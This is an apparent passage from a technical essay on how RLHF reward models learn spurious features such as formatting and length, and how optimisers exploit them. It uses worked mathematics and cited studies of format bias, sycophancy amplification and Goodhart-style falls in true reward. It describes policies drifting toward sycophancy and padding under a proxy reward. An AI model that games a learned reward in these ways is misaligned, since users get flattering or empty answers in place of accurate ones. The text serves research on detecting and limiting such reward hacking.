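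In Tibshirani's general form of the stagewise algorithm, each step is the small change in the weights that lowers the loss most within a fixed limit on its size. If the limit is on the sum of absolute changes, the best step changes only one weight, which is forward stagewise regression. If the limit is on the sum of squared changes, the best step changes every weight in proportion to its gradient, which is ordinary gradient descent. In the worked example, the first gradient step would change the weights on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $s$ in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1.155. Polish would account for 40% of the initial fall in error instead of all of it, and the effective number of features behind that fall would be 2.9 instead of 1.

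The objection is therefore largely right for a linear model. Gradient descent favours the same features as greedy selection, but only mildly. Strong concentration in a network needs a further cause, and there are at least three candidates.

**Gradient starvation** happens when one feature fits the training labels so well that it removes the signal from which the model would have learned others. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the push on the weight of feature $i$ is

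$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)\,\Delta\phi_i\big]$$

where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice. Once the scores differ by 4 in the right direction, the comparison pushes about 28 times more weakly than at the start, whichever feature produced the difference.

Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is 4 units longer and has 1 more unit of correct facts. Either feature alone predicts every label. Gradient descent starting from zero weights raises the weights on length and facts in the ratio 4:1, so length supplies 16 of every 17 points of score difference. When the score difference reaches 4, the weight on facts is only 0.24. If two answers are equally long but one has 1 more unit of correct facts, this reward model gives the more factual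 answer a 56% chance of being preferred. A model trained on facts alone until the scores differed by 4 would give it a 98% chance.

The calculation assumes that the score is linear, that the pairs are identical and that length has a larger numerical range. If the data included enough pairs in which length and facts conflict, the loss on those pairs would stay high and the weight on facts would recover. Starvation is therefore worst when the training data contain few such pairs.

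**One-feature-at-a-time learning** appears when a network has more than one layer, even if it has no nonlinear parts. Take the simplest case, in which each feature passes through two adjustable factors, so that its overall weight is $w_i = u_i v_i$. Let the two factors start equal and small. Under squared error and very small steps, gradient descent on the factors gives

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = 2\,w_i\,g_i$$

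where $g_i$ is the feature's current inner product with the residual. In a one-layer model the rate is just $g_i$. The extra factor of $w_i$ means that weights grow in proportion to their size, so a small advantage compounds.

If the features are uncorrelated and feature $i$ has a true weight of $c_i$, then $g_i = c_i - w_i$ and the equation has an exact solution, an S-shaped curve:

$$w_i(t) = \frac{c_i}{1+\left(\frac{c_i}{w_i(0)}-1\right)e^{-2c_i t}}$$

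Suppose a two-layer model learns two features whose true weights are 1 and 0.5, and both weights start at one millionth. When the stronger feature reaches 99% of its final weight, the weaker one has reached only 2% of its own. A one-layer model starting from zero would bring both to 99% at the same time. The two-layer model therefore learns features nearly one by one, in the same order as greedy selection, even though its training algorithm has no explicit selection step.

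In the polish example, the weight on $s$ initially grows like $e^{2.31t}$, and the weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ grow like $e^{2t}$. If all three weights start at one millionth, the weight on $s$ is more than four times either of the others by $t=5$. It eventually falls towards zero, but slowly. Late in training it shrinks like $1.5/t$, so halving the remaining reliance on polish requires doubling the total training time.

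These results depend on small initial weights, very small training steps and a separate path through the network for each feature. A reward model usually begins as a pretrained language model whose internal features are already strong and share most of their weights, so the equations don't apply directly. The results do show that a model can learn features one after another without sparse selection.

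**Simplicity bias** is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the features that are easiest to compute, even when harder ones predict the labels equally well. The two-layer model suggests how this could arise. In the earlier training data, every extra correct fact comes with exactly 50 extra words, so the two features can be scaled to be identical. Their inner products with the residual are then always equal, so their weights grow by the same factor and keep their initial ratio. If the network starts with a weight of one thousandth on word count and one millionth on facts, it ends with 99.9% of the total weight on word count. In a one-layer model, both weights would increase by the same amount and end up nearly equal. When two features fit the data equally well, the starting network determines which one dominates, and word count is probably much easier to compute from a pretrained model's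 activations than the number of correct facts.

All three mechanisms produce unequal weights rather than exact zeros. That is enough for concentration, which depends on shares.

### Format features in trained reward models

Reward models in use do pick up features of this kind. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested several by taking answers that contained a format such as bold text, removing only that format, and recording how often the model preferred the original. They used 200 pairs for each format and counted ties as half a win, so an indifferent model would score 50%. For one open reward model, FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, they also report how common each format was in its training data:

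| Format | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | Reward model prefers the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

In all six cases, the model favours the format if it was more common among preferred answers and disfavours it if it was less common. However, the strength of the preference does not depend on how large the difference was. The share of answers with bold text differed by less than one percentage point between preferred and rejected answers, yet the model favoured bold text almost every time.

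A win rate measures how often a format raises the score, not by how much. If bold text added only 0.01 points, the bold answer would win every comparison with an otherwise identical one, but the bonus would contribute almost nothing to a policy's gain. These figures therefore show which formats the reward model favours, but not how concentrated its weights are.

Observational data also leave open whether the format itself caused the preference, since answers with bold text may differ in other ways. To test this, Zhang and colleagues introduced the bias themselves. They took 71,600 comparisons of answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every one that contained the format being tested. They then added a small number of pairs that were identical except for the format, always marking the formatted answer as preferred, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model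 for one pass through the data.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points near 50%, so the first small rise for bold text could be chance. The rise to 88.0% is too large to be chance, and it took at most about 500 biased pairs.

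The Bradley–Terry gradient may explain why so few added pairs are enough. The two responses in each added pair differ only in format, so only the format can reduce the loss on these pairs. The rest of the data contain no examples of the format, so they do not counteract this. In a linear reward model, the added pairs would keep raising the format's weight for as long as training continued, and their number would affect only how fast it rose. Ordinary preference data are less one-sided, so the experiment probably overstates how easily a format bias develops by accident.

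A reward model can acquire a new feature without relying on it at the expense of others. When Zhang and colleagues injected biases toward bold text and lists in equal amounts, the preference for bold text tended to dominate. Equal evidence for the two features apparently produced unequal reliance, as the mechanisms above would predict, but they don't report the figures for the equal mixture. They therefore used twice as many list pairs in the combined experiment, and the resulting model preferred bold text 83.0% of the time and lists 80.0%.

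### What ties reveal about spurious reliance

If reliance comes from correlations in the data, then comparisons without those correlations should weaken it. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a direct alignment method in which $\beta\log[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$ serves as an implicit reward. The paper separates core features, on which preferences depend, from spurious ones, which can gain weight in two ways. A spurious feature may simply be more common among preferred answers, as bold text was above, or it may be correlated with differences in core features and predict preferences through them, as polish does. Both effects come from the distribution of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons from the same distribution does not remove them.

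This is compatible with the worked example, where the model ends up giving polish no weight. In that example, a function of the form the model fits can express quality exactly in terms of accuracy and clarity, and training runs to completion. In real preference training, either condition may fail.

The remedy is a tie, a pair of answers with the same core features and different spurious ones, in which either answer is equally likely to be labelled the winner. Let $m$ be the difference in implicit reward between the two answers and $d$ the difference in their spurious features. The loss, averaged over the two possible labels, has the gradient

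$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d$$

If the model scores the two answers equally, $m$ is zero and training on the tie doesn't change the model. The push grows with $m$ and then levels off, reaching 46% of its maximum at $m=1$ and 96% at $m=4$.

Moya and colleagues measure a model's total reliance on spurious features by its spurious energy, which is the average square of the spurious part of the score difference. This measure pools all the spurious features, so it doesn't show whether one of them dominates. They then derive how much each tie would reduce the energy. A tie that pushes the model strongly is not always useful, because the model refits its other weights in response, and some ties raise the energy.

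In a log-linear policy, log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. For such a policy with ten core and ten spurious features, the prediction gave the right direction of change for 99.8% of individual ties. Exact influence takes a lot of computation in a large network, so Moya and colleagues also tried choosing the ties with the largest $|m|$. On test data with the spurious correlations reversed, 100 ties chosen this way gave the log-linear model the same accuracy as about 300 chosen at random.

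The method also helped where the theory no longer applies. For a small neural reward model that received the features only after a random nonlinear mixing, 500 selected ties raised accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points over 500 random ones. Moya and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model to recommend hotels, with seven fields such as building age as spurious features. On the reversed test, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a task where the safer of two answers usually had more emojis during training and fewer at test, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones. These tasks were built so that the spurious features were known and could be altered without changing the content. To use the method on ordinary preference data, someone would first have to construct pairs of equal quality, which is easy when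 the spurious feature is emojis and much harder when it is length.

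## How an optimiser divides its effort between features

How a policy changes depends on what limits the optimiser as well as on the reward model's weights. A policy may respond to a reward with many weighted features by changing only one of them, or to a reward with a single weighted feature by changing several. If a frozen reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, $r=\sum_i w_i\phi_i$, and optimisation shifts the average of feature $i$ by $\Delta_i$, the learned reward rises by $\sum_i w_i\Delta_i$. This sum puts no limit on the shifts, so how the optimiser divides its effort depends on what does limit them.

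### Three limits on movement

In this example, three features have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each feature is measured in units of its own standard deviation, and the optimiser has a movement budget of 1.

If the budget is an L1 limit on total movement, $\sum_i|\Delta_i|\le 1$, then shifting 0.1 of it from the second feature to the first always adds 0.02 to the reward, so the optimiser does best by putting the whole budget into the first feature.

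An L2 limit caps the sum of squared movements, $\sum_i\Delta_i^2\le 1$. Small movements use very little of this budget, since moving a feature by 0.1 uses only 0.01 of it. The optimiser therefore does best by moving every feature at least a little, in proportion to its weight.

If the budget limits only the largest single movement, so that $|\Delta_i|\le 1$ for each feature, then moving one feature doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The optimiser therefore does best by moving every feature as far as the limit allows.

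| Limit | Movements | Gain in reward | Shares of the gain | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total movement (L1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 |
| Sum of squares (L2) | 0.81, 0.49, 0.32 | 0.62 | 66%, 24%, 11% | 2.0 |
| Largest movement | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.6 |

Tibshirani gives a rule that covers every limit of this kind. The largest gain per unit of budget is the size of the weights, measured in the dual of the norm that defines the limit. In the table, these gains are the largest weight (0.50), the square root of the sum of squared weights (0.62) and the sum of the weights (1.00).

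The L1 result depends on how much effort we assign to changing each feature. If a standard deviation of extra length takes three times as much effort to produce as a standard deviation of extra headings, the optimiser should compare each feature's weight divided by the effort needed to change it, and the feature with the largest weight may not be the best choice. When two features give the same return on effort, every split between them is equally good, so an L1 limit allows concentration on one feature but does not force it.

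A quadratic limit doesn't guarantee any particular degree of concentration. Each feature's share of the gain is proportional to the square of its weight, which favours strong features, but many weak ones can offset this. If a reward model has one feature with a weight of 1 and 100 features with weights of 0.1, the first feature supplies only half the gain.

### Which limit a method resembles

A search program that tries edits one at a time and keeps the one with the largest gain comes closest to the L1 limit. If each edit changes one feature by a small fixed amount and every edit takes the same effort, the program performs forward stagewise selection.

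Prompt mutation makes random changes to a system's standing instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It resembles the L1 limit if each mutation targets one habit, and the L2 limit if each mutation changes many habits at random. The search chooses instructions greedily, but a single instruction can change many features. An instruction to be thorough, for example, may add length, headings and caveats. Suppose each mutation changes the features by independent, normally distributed amounts with equal variance. The best of $k$ mutations then has an expected change proportional to $w$, as under the L2 limit. For $k=8$, it moves an average of 1.42 standard deviations in the direction of $w$.

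Common training methods do not cap the change in each feature separately. Adam, the usual algorithm for training neural networks, rescales the steps for the network's weights to roughly similar sizes. But equal changes to the weights can produce very unequal changes in the features of the answers.

Training under a KL penalty resembles the quadratic limit, and the match is exact if the features are normally distributed.

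### The KL case with normally distributed features

Let the features of the reference policy's answers to a prompt have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to rescaling, and $r$ depends only on the features, so the distribution of the features gets the same multiplier. The logarithm of the new density is, up to a constant,

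$$-\tfrac12(\phi-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu)+\tfrac1\beta w^\top\phi$$

Completing the square turns this into

$$-\tfrac12(\phi-\mu-\Delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu-\Delta)+\text{constant},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}=\lambda\Sigma w$$

The features therefore keep the same covariance $\Sigma$, and their mean moves by $\Delta = \lambda\Sigma w$. The KL divergence from the reference policy is $\tfrac12\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, which is half the squared size of this shift, measured relative to the features' spread.

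Nothing here is sparse. A feature stays where it was only if its entry in $\Sigma w$ happens to be zero. If the features are uncorrelated and feature $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, its contribution to the gain is

$$c_i = w_i\Delta_i=\lambda\,w_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, again with unit variance, give shares of 66%, 24% and 11% and an effective number of 2.0. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 multiplies the gain by four, from 0.38 to 1.52, and the KL divergence by sixteen, from 0.19 to 3.04, but does not change the shares. In this model, how concentrated a policy is depends on the weights and variances, not on the strength of optimisation.

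The variances can matter more than the weights. If the feature with a weight of 0.2 had a variance of 10, it would supply 54% of the gain, and the feature with a weight of 0.5 would supply 34%. The KL penalty for changing a feature by a given amount is smaller when that feature already varies a lot under the reference policy. Length is a plausible example, since a model may answer the same question in 50 words or 500.

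When features are correlated, drift can be a misleading guide to which ones are rewarded. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point per unit of detail and nothing for headings, each feature has unit variance, and their correlation is 0.6. At $\lambda=1$, detail rises by 1 and headings by 0.6. A rewarded feature can even fall. With weights of 1 on detail and 0.2 on brevity, and a correlation of −0.6 between them, detail rises by 0.88 and brevity falls by 0.40.

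Best-of-$n$ divides the gain in the same way. For normally distributed features, the selected answer has an expected shift of

$$\Delta=m_n\frac{\Sigma w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ standard normal draws, about 1.77 for $n=16$. The direction is again $\Sigma w$, so the shares do not change.

Replacing the KL penalty with another penalty on distributions may not change how the gain is split between features. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability over the reference distribution, and they prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward under such a penalty. With a penalty of weight $c$, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $1+(r-\mathbb{E}[r])/2c$, where $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the average reward under the reference policy, as long as no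 answer's multiplier reaches zero. The average feature values then shift by $\Sigma w/2c$, so the chi-squared penalty splits the gain between features just as the KL penalty does, though it may well limit damage from extreme answers.

All of these results require a linear reward, and the KL and best-of-$n$ results also require normally distributed features. If the tails are heavier or lighter, the shares can change with $\lambda$.

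### When a behaviour becomes more common

A more general result covers any distribution and any reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of language models to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Let $g(x,y)$ be any bounded measure of behaviour, for example 1 if the answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. They prove that, for the optimal KL-penalised policy,

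$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{\lambda r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{\lambda r}$ among the reference policy's answers. Under weak pressure, the right-hand side is approximately $\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g,r)$, so a yes-or-no behaviour becomes more common when answers that show it score higher on average than answers that don't. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction of the change.

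Optimisation can increase a behaviour even if the reward model doesn't score it directly. For example, if answers that endorse the user's view are usually warmer, and the reward model gives warmer answers higher scores, optimisation can make endorsement more common.

Shapira and colleagues also show that, at any pressure $\lambda$, the average of $g$ changes with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the covariance of $g$ and $r$ under the current policy. For normal features and a linear reward, this covariance stays constant as $\lambda$ rises, so the total change in the feature averages is again $\lambda\Sigma w$.

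The starting frequency matters for yes-or-no behaviours. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that show the behaviour, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{\lambda r}$ among answers with and without it. The change in the share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose every answer that endorses the false belief scores one point more than every answer that corrects it, and $\lambda=1$. A reference policy that endorses the belief 50% of the time will do so 73% of the time after optimisation, while one that endorses it 1% of the time will do so only 2.7% of the time.

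If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly and data are unlimited, the reward gap in favour of endorsement equals the average log-odds with which raters choose an endorsing answer over a correcting one. The gap therefore depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer in each pair, as well as on how often they prefer endorsement. Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. The average log-odds are $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60=-0.09$, so the learned reward slightly favours correction, although raters choose endorsement more often than not in 90% of the pairs.

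Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap favours endorsement in practice. They took factual questions to which the user had attached a wrong belief, and for each one instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then ran best-of-$n$ on ordinary answers from a different model. Endorsement increased with $n$ on the prompts where the reward gap favoured it, and decreased on the others.

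This is decent evidence for the direction of drift, since the gap was measured on one set of answers and tested on another. But it doesn't measure concentration, because a behaviour can satisfy the covariance condition while accounting for almost none of the gain, and hundreds of behaviours can satisfy it at once.

### Why a greedy optimiser stays with its first feature

Stagewise regression moves on to new features because fitting a feature reduces its correlation with the residual. In the example, polish had the highest correlation at first, but fitting it lowered that correlation until accuracy and clarity matched it.

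Maximising a frozen linear reward involves no residual, so one more unit of feature $i$ adds $w_i$ to the score at every step. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and steps of 0.01, a greedy optimiser raises only the first feature. After a thousand steps it has moved that feature by 10, for a gain of 5 and an effective number of 1. An optimiser with a quadratic limit on each step also keeps the same direction throughout, but it raises all three features in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2.

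So the analogy between policy training and stagewise selection fails unless something makes a feature less rewarding the more the policy uses it. A KL penalty can do this. For uncorrelated normal features with unit variance, the penalised objective is

$$\sum_i\Big(w_i\Delta_i-\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta_i^2\Big)$$

and the net gain from moving feature $i$ slightly further is $w_i-\beta\Delta_i$. This shrinks as the feature moves, like a feature's inner product with the residual in regression. At $\beta=1$, a greedy optimiser raises the first feature alone until $\Delta_1=0.2$, where its net gain has fallen to 0.3. It then raises the first two together until they reach 0.3 and 0.1, and after that all three until they reach 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These are the steps of stagewise regression with the reward's weights as the target. The effective number of features rises from 1 to 2.0 along the way, so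 stopping early leaves the policy more concentrated.

The match requires an optimiser that moves one feature at a time. An edit search with a KL penalty might come close to this, but PPO does not, because a gradient step changes many features at once. In PPO, the penalty affects how far the features move more than the order in which they start moving.

### Diminishing returns

The reward itself can also flatten. A first heading may raise the score noticeably and a tenth hardly at all. To model this, let $t_i$ be the effort spent on feature $i$, and let the reward be

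$$\sum_i a_i\log(1+t_i),\qquad a=(3,2,1)$$

The return on a little more effort is $a_i/(1+t_i)$, so the three features start with returns of 3, 2 and 1. A greedy optimiser works on only the first feature until its return has fallen to 2, at $t_1=0.5$. It then works on the first two, keeping their returns equal until both have fallen to 1, at $t_1=2$ and $t_2=1$. After that, it increases its effort on all three together.

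| Total effort | $t_1, t_2, t_3$ | Shares of the gain | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 70%, 30%, 0% | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5, 3, 1 | 61%, 31%, 8% | 2.1 |

As total effort grows without limit, the shares approach 50%, 33% and 17%, and the effective number of features approaches 2.6. The greedy path is also the best way to divide any given total effort, because returns always fall and each feature's return depends only on its own effort. In this model, effort is concentrated early on and spreads across the features as optimisation continues.

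### When the useful features run out

In the logarithmic example, returns shrink but never reach zero. Returns on real features can reach zero, because a model can't raise its accuracy beyond what it is able to work out, and an answer can only become so clear.

In the polish example, a one-feature fit produced the learned reward $\tfrac23(x_1+x_2+d)$, where $x_1$ is accuracy, $x_2$ is clarity and $d$ is formatting. True quality is $x_1+x_2$. Suppose accuracy and clarity can each rise by 1 unit and formatting by 10. With a quadratic limit on each step, all three rise at the same rate at first. When each has risen by 1, the learned reward and true quality have both gained 2 points, and the effective number of features is 3.

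After that, all further gain comes from $d$. When formatting has risen by 10 units, the learned reward has gained 8 points and true quality is still up by only 2. Formatting supplies 83% of the gain, and the effective number has dropped to 1.4. Measuring concentration at the early point would have shown an even split.

The switch is more gradual under a KL penalty. Once nearly all answers are as accurate as the model can make them, accuracy hardly varies, so its covariance with the reward shrinks and average accuracy gradually stops rising. The amount of formatting still varies, so it keeps increasing.

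With linear returns, the effective number of features stays constant in the normal model as optimisation pressure increases. Diminishing returns raise it, and hard ceilings can lower it sharply when few features lack a ceiling. Whether more pressure concentrates effort on fewer features therefore depends on which features saturate first.

### Attributes that the reward omits

In the formatting example, true quality levels off but doesn't fall. It would fall only if formatting displaced something useful, for instance because readers will look at only so many words. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this tradeoff in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and true utility rises with each one. Raising any attribute also uses more of a limited resource, so once the resource is used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each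 attribute has a lower bound. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest.

They prove that if optimisation of the proxy settles at some state, every ignored attribute is at its lower bound there. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an ignored attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. That would increase the proxy, so optimisation could not have settled at that state.

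Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 3, 6 and 7, for a total of 17, and that none can go below zero. Maximising the sum of revenue and engagement quality moves the attributes to 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The best possible state has every attribute at 5, for a total of 20.

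The theorem determines what happens to the ignored attributes but not how the gains are divided between the rewarded ones. Here the optimiser divides them equally because the constraint is quadratic. If the constraint were on the plain sum, every split would score the same when the weights were equal, and any difference in weight would send everything to the attribute with the larger weight.

An ignored attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when optimising a proxy drives true utility below any given level. This happens for every incomplete proxy, given a low enough bound on an ignored attribute, if and only if the feasible states with at least a given utility form a closed and bounded set, whatever that utility is. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme change must be either impossible or bad. Under some technical conditions, it is enough that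 each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, as it grows. They also show that if the optimiser can hold the ignored attributes fixed, a suitably chosen proxy gains exactly as much as true utility does.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the closed-and-bounded condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because lower bounds can prevent the harm. Suppose true utility is $x+y$, neither can go below zero, and the constraint is $2^x+2^y\le20$. Optimising $x$ alone ends at about $x=4.25$, $y=0$. This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. The condition is too strong because it excludes every true utility with a worst possible value, and optimising a proxy can do harm there too.

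Neth proposes a different condition. It requires that some attribute the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. When both hold, optimising the proxy must leave things worse than they were at the start. The condition plausibly holds for accuracy in medical advice, because polish can't make up for an answer with nothing right in it.

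These theorems all describe optimisation that has run to completion, and none of them gives a rate. A KL-limited policy stops well short of that point. In the normal model, an omitted attribute has zero weight and changes by its entry in $\lambda\Sigma w$. It does not change if it is uncorrelated with the reward across the reference policy's answers, rises if the correlation is positive, and falls only if the correlation is negative. Developers can check this correlation before they train anything.

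### How constraints turn the path

The route to the end point also matters, because real training stops partway. Suppose a unit of useful content takes 200 words, a unit of padding takes 100, and answers cannot exceed 600 words. The learned reward is content plus padding, and the true reward is content alone. An answer starts with one unit of each. An optimiser that always takes the steepest direction raises both equally until the answer has two units of each and reaches the word limit. It can then raise the learned reward further by replacing each unit of content with two of padding, until the answer has six units of padding and no content. Over these stages, the learned reward rises from 2 to 4 to 6, while the true reward rises from 1 to 2 and then falls to 0.

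If the lengths are swapped, so that padding takes 200 words per unit and content takes 100, the first stage is the same. At the limit, however, the optimiser removes padding to make room for content and ends with six units of content. The learned reward again goes from 2 to 4 to 6, so the two cases can't be told apart from the learned reward alone, but the true reward goes from 1 to 2 to 6.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain falls in true reward with the same geometry. They assume a finite number of states and actions and describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Every reward is then linear in these frequencies, and the possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Steepest ascent on the learned reward starts in a straight line. The true reward rises along this line if the path starts in the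 interior and the angle between the learned and true rewards is below 90°. Whenever the path hits a face, it turns and continues along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

The true reward can begin to fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and the perpendicular to the face. In the word-limit example, these angles are 45° and 18°. The swapped case has the same angles but no fall, so meeting the condition does not guarantee one. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the learned reward gained per unit of distance never increases along the path. Later faces are therefore closer to perpendicular to the learned reward, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

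If a prompt has finitely many possible answers, the feature averages that a policy can achieve also form a polytope, because they are weighted averages of the answers' features. But a KL-penalised policy keeps some probability on every answer that the reference policy can give, so its path bends near a face instead of turning sharply at it.

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases in small simulated environments such as grids and random decision processes. They made their learned rewards by blending two random reward functions, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often this happens with language models.

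The proposed remedy is to stop training early. If the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, training should stop once the learned reward gained per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the learned reward's vector. In the word-limit example with $\theta=45°$, the threshold is 1. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 before the limit and 0.45 after it, so the rule stops training at the limit. This prevents a loss of 2 points in the first case but forgoes a gain of 4 in the swapped one. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but gave up an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee against such falls doesn't hold if the real angle is larger than $\theta$, and nobody can determine that angle from the learned reward.

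## Which features win early and which win under strong pressure

The KL-penalised optimum shows where training is heading, but not which behaviours appear first. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the policy samples, so a common habit tends to be reinforced sooner than a rare one with the same reward. Under strong pressure, a rare answer can overtake common ones if the reward model gives it the highest score.

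### Common habits rise first

Suppose a policy sometimes ends an answer with a summary and, independently, sometimes includes a worked example. Each habit adds $D$ points to the learned reward. Before optimisation, 10% of answers have a summary and 1% have a worked example. Each habit has one adjustable number, its logit $z$, which sets its frequency through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$.

A habit with frequency $p$ adds $Dp$ to the expected reward. Gradient ascent on that quantity gives

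$$\frac{dz}{dt}=D\,p(1-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=D\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Rarity slows a habit in two ways. The policy seldom samples it, so its logit gets little push, and a given change in the logit moves a small probability less than a middling one. Summaries therefore start out spreading 83 times as fast as worked examples. If $u=(1-p_0)/p_0$ is the odds against a habit at the start, the time it takes to reach 50% is

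$$\frac{u-1/u+2\log u}{D}$$

For summaries $u$ is 9 and the time is $13.3/D$. For worked examples $u$ is 99 and the time is $108/D$.

| Time | Summaries | Worked examples | Summaries' share of the gain | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13.3/D$ | 50% | 1.1% | 99.6% | 1.01 |
| $108/D$ | 99% | 50% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Without limit | 100% | 100% | 48% | 2.0 |

The reward model gives summaries and worked examples equal reward, so the early concentration comes entirely from the reference policy. A developer who stopped at $13.3/D$ would find one feature accounting for almost all of the gain. Worked examples would need about eight times as much reward as summaries to reach 50% at the same point.

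These figures assume exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, and 53% of batches of 64 answers contain no worked example, so they provide no information about how including one affects the reward.

The natural gradient removes much of the gap. It measures step size by the change in the output distribution rather than in the weights. In this example it divides the ordinary gradient by $p(1-p)$, so both logits rise at the constant rate $D$. Summaries then reach 50% after $2.2/D$ and worked examples after $4.6/D$. The KL-penalised optimum adds $\lambda D$ to each logit, so it passes through the same frequencies as $\lambda$ rises. This path still favours the common habit by a factor of about two, compared with eight under ordinary gradient ascent. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the natural gradient is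 impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter.

Real habits also share parameters, so they don't rise independently. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out the consequence for a policy in which each output's logit is a weighted sum of its features $\phi(y)$. Let $A(y)$ be the output's reward minus the policy's current average. The logit of output $y$ then changes at the rate

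$$\pi(y)A(y)\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

An output's own push scales with its probability, as in the two-habit example. The sum also includes pushes from outputs with similar features. An output with probability 0.01, an advantage of 1 and a feature vector of length 1 gives itself a push of 0.01. Another output with probability 0.1, the same advantage and an inner product of 0.5 with the first adds 0.05. A rare behaviour can therefore rise early if it resembles a common one that the reward model scores highly, or fall if the common one scores badly.

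### Reward variance and the speed of learning

If every answer to a prompt gets nearly the same score, there is little to reinforce. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores across the current policy's answers to one prompt. A habit with frequency $p$ and a bonus of $D$ contributes $D^2p(1-p)$, which is $0.09D^2$ for summaries at the start and $0.0099D^2$ for worked examples. A feature that never varies in the policy's answers contributes nothing, however large its weight in the reward model.

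The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance to the power $-1/3$, so a thousandfold cut in variance raises this minimum tenfold. This holds for both the learned reward and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. Even a model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can make training very slow if it gives them nearly equal rewards.

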